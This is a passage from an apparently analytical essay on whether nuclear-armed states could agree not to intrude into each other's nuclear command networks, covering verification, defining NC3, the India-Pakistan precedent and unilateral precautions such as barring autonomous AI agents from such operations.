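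### Putting NC3 off limits to cyber operations

Besides promising to keep humans in control of their own command systems, nuclear-armed states could agree not to intrude into one another's nuclear command networks, as Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014. Such an agreement would address the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, in which one government secretly believes it can block another's launch orders. It would also give an officer who found an unexplained fault in a warning system less reason to suspect an enemy.

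The agreement would be hard to verify because a state cannot inspect its rivals' cyber units, and it learns of a violation only if it finds the intruder and works out who sent it. A government that thinks secret access could save its cities in a war has a strong motive to sign the agreement and keep that access. Intelligence services also want to spy on rivals to learn whether they are preparing to launch, so they would more easily accept an agreement that banned only sabotage. But, as Buchanan's argument implies, a defender could not easily tell whether an intruder was only spying.

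The parties would also have to decide what counts as NC3. A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. A list of command networks would help states avoid attacking them by accident, but it would also show a dishonest rival where to find them. And if a state listed every satellite and data centre that its nuclear and conventional forces share, its opponent would have to refrain from attacking much of what supports that state's conventional war effort.

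States might more readily accept a narrower rule, under which they promise not to disrupt systems used only for nuclear warning and launch orders, then gradually move those functions off shared networks. Each state would benefit more from the promise if it separated its systems, and doing so would reduce entanglement. Schneider's theory implies that a first striker could identify separate systems more easily, so each state would also need enough of them for some to survive if the promise failed.

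Even a rule that everyone obeyed would not have prevented the failures of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2010, because no enemy caused them. It would not cover missiles or jamming either. But a government could adopt part of it alone by requiring a senior official's approval for any operation near a rival's nuclear network and barring autonomous AI agents from such operations. A state that wants to avoid starting a nuclear war by accident has reason to take these precautions even if its rivals do not.
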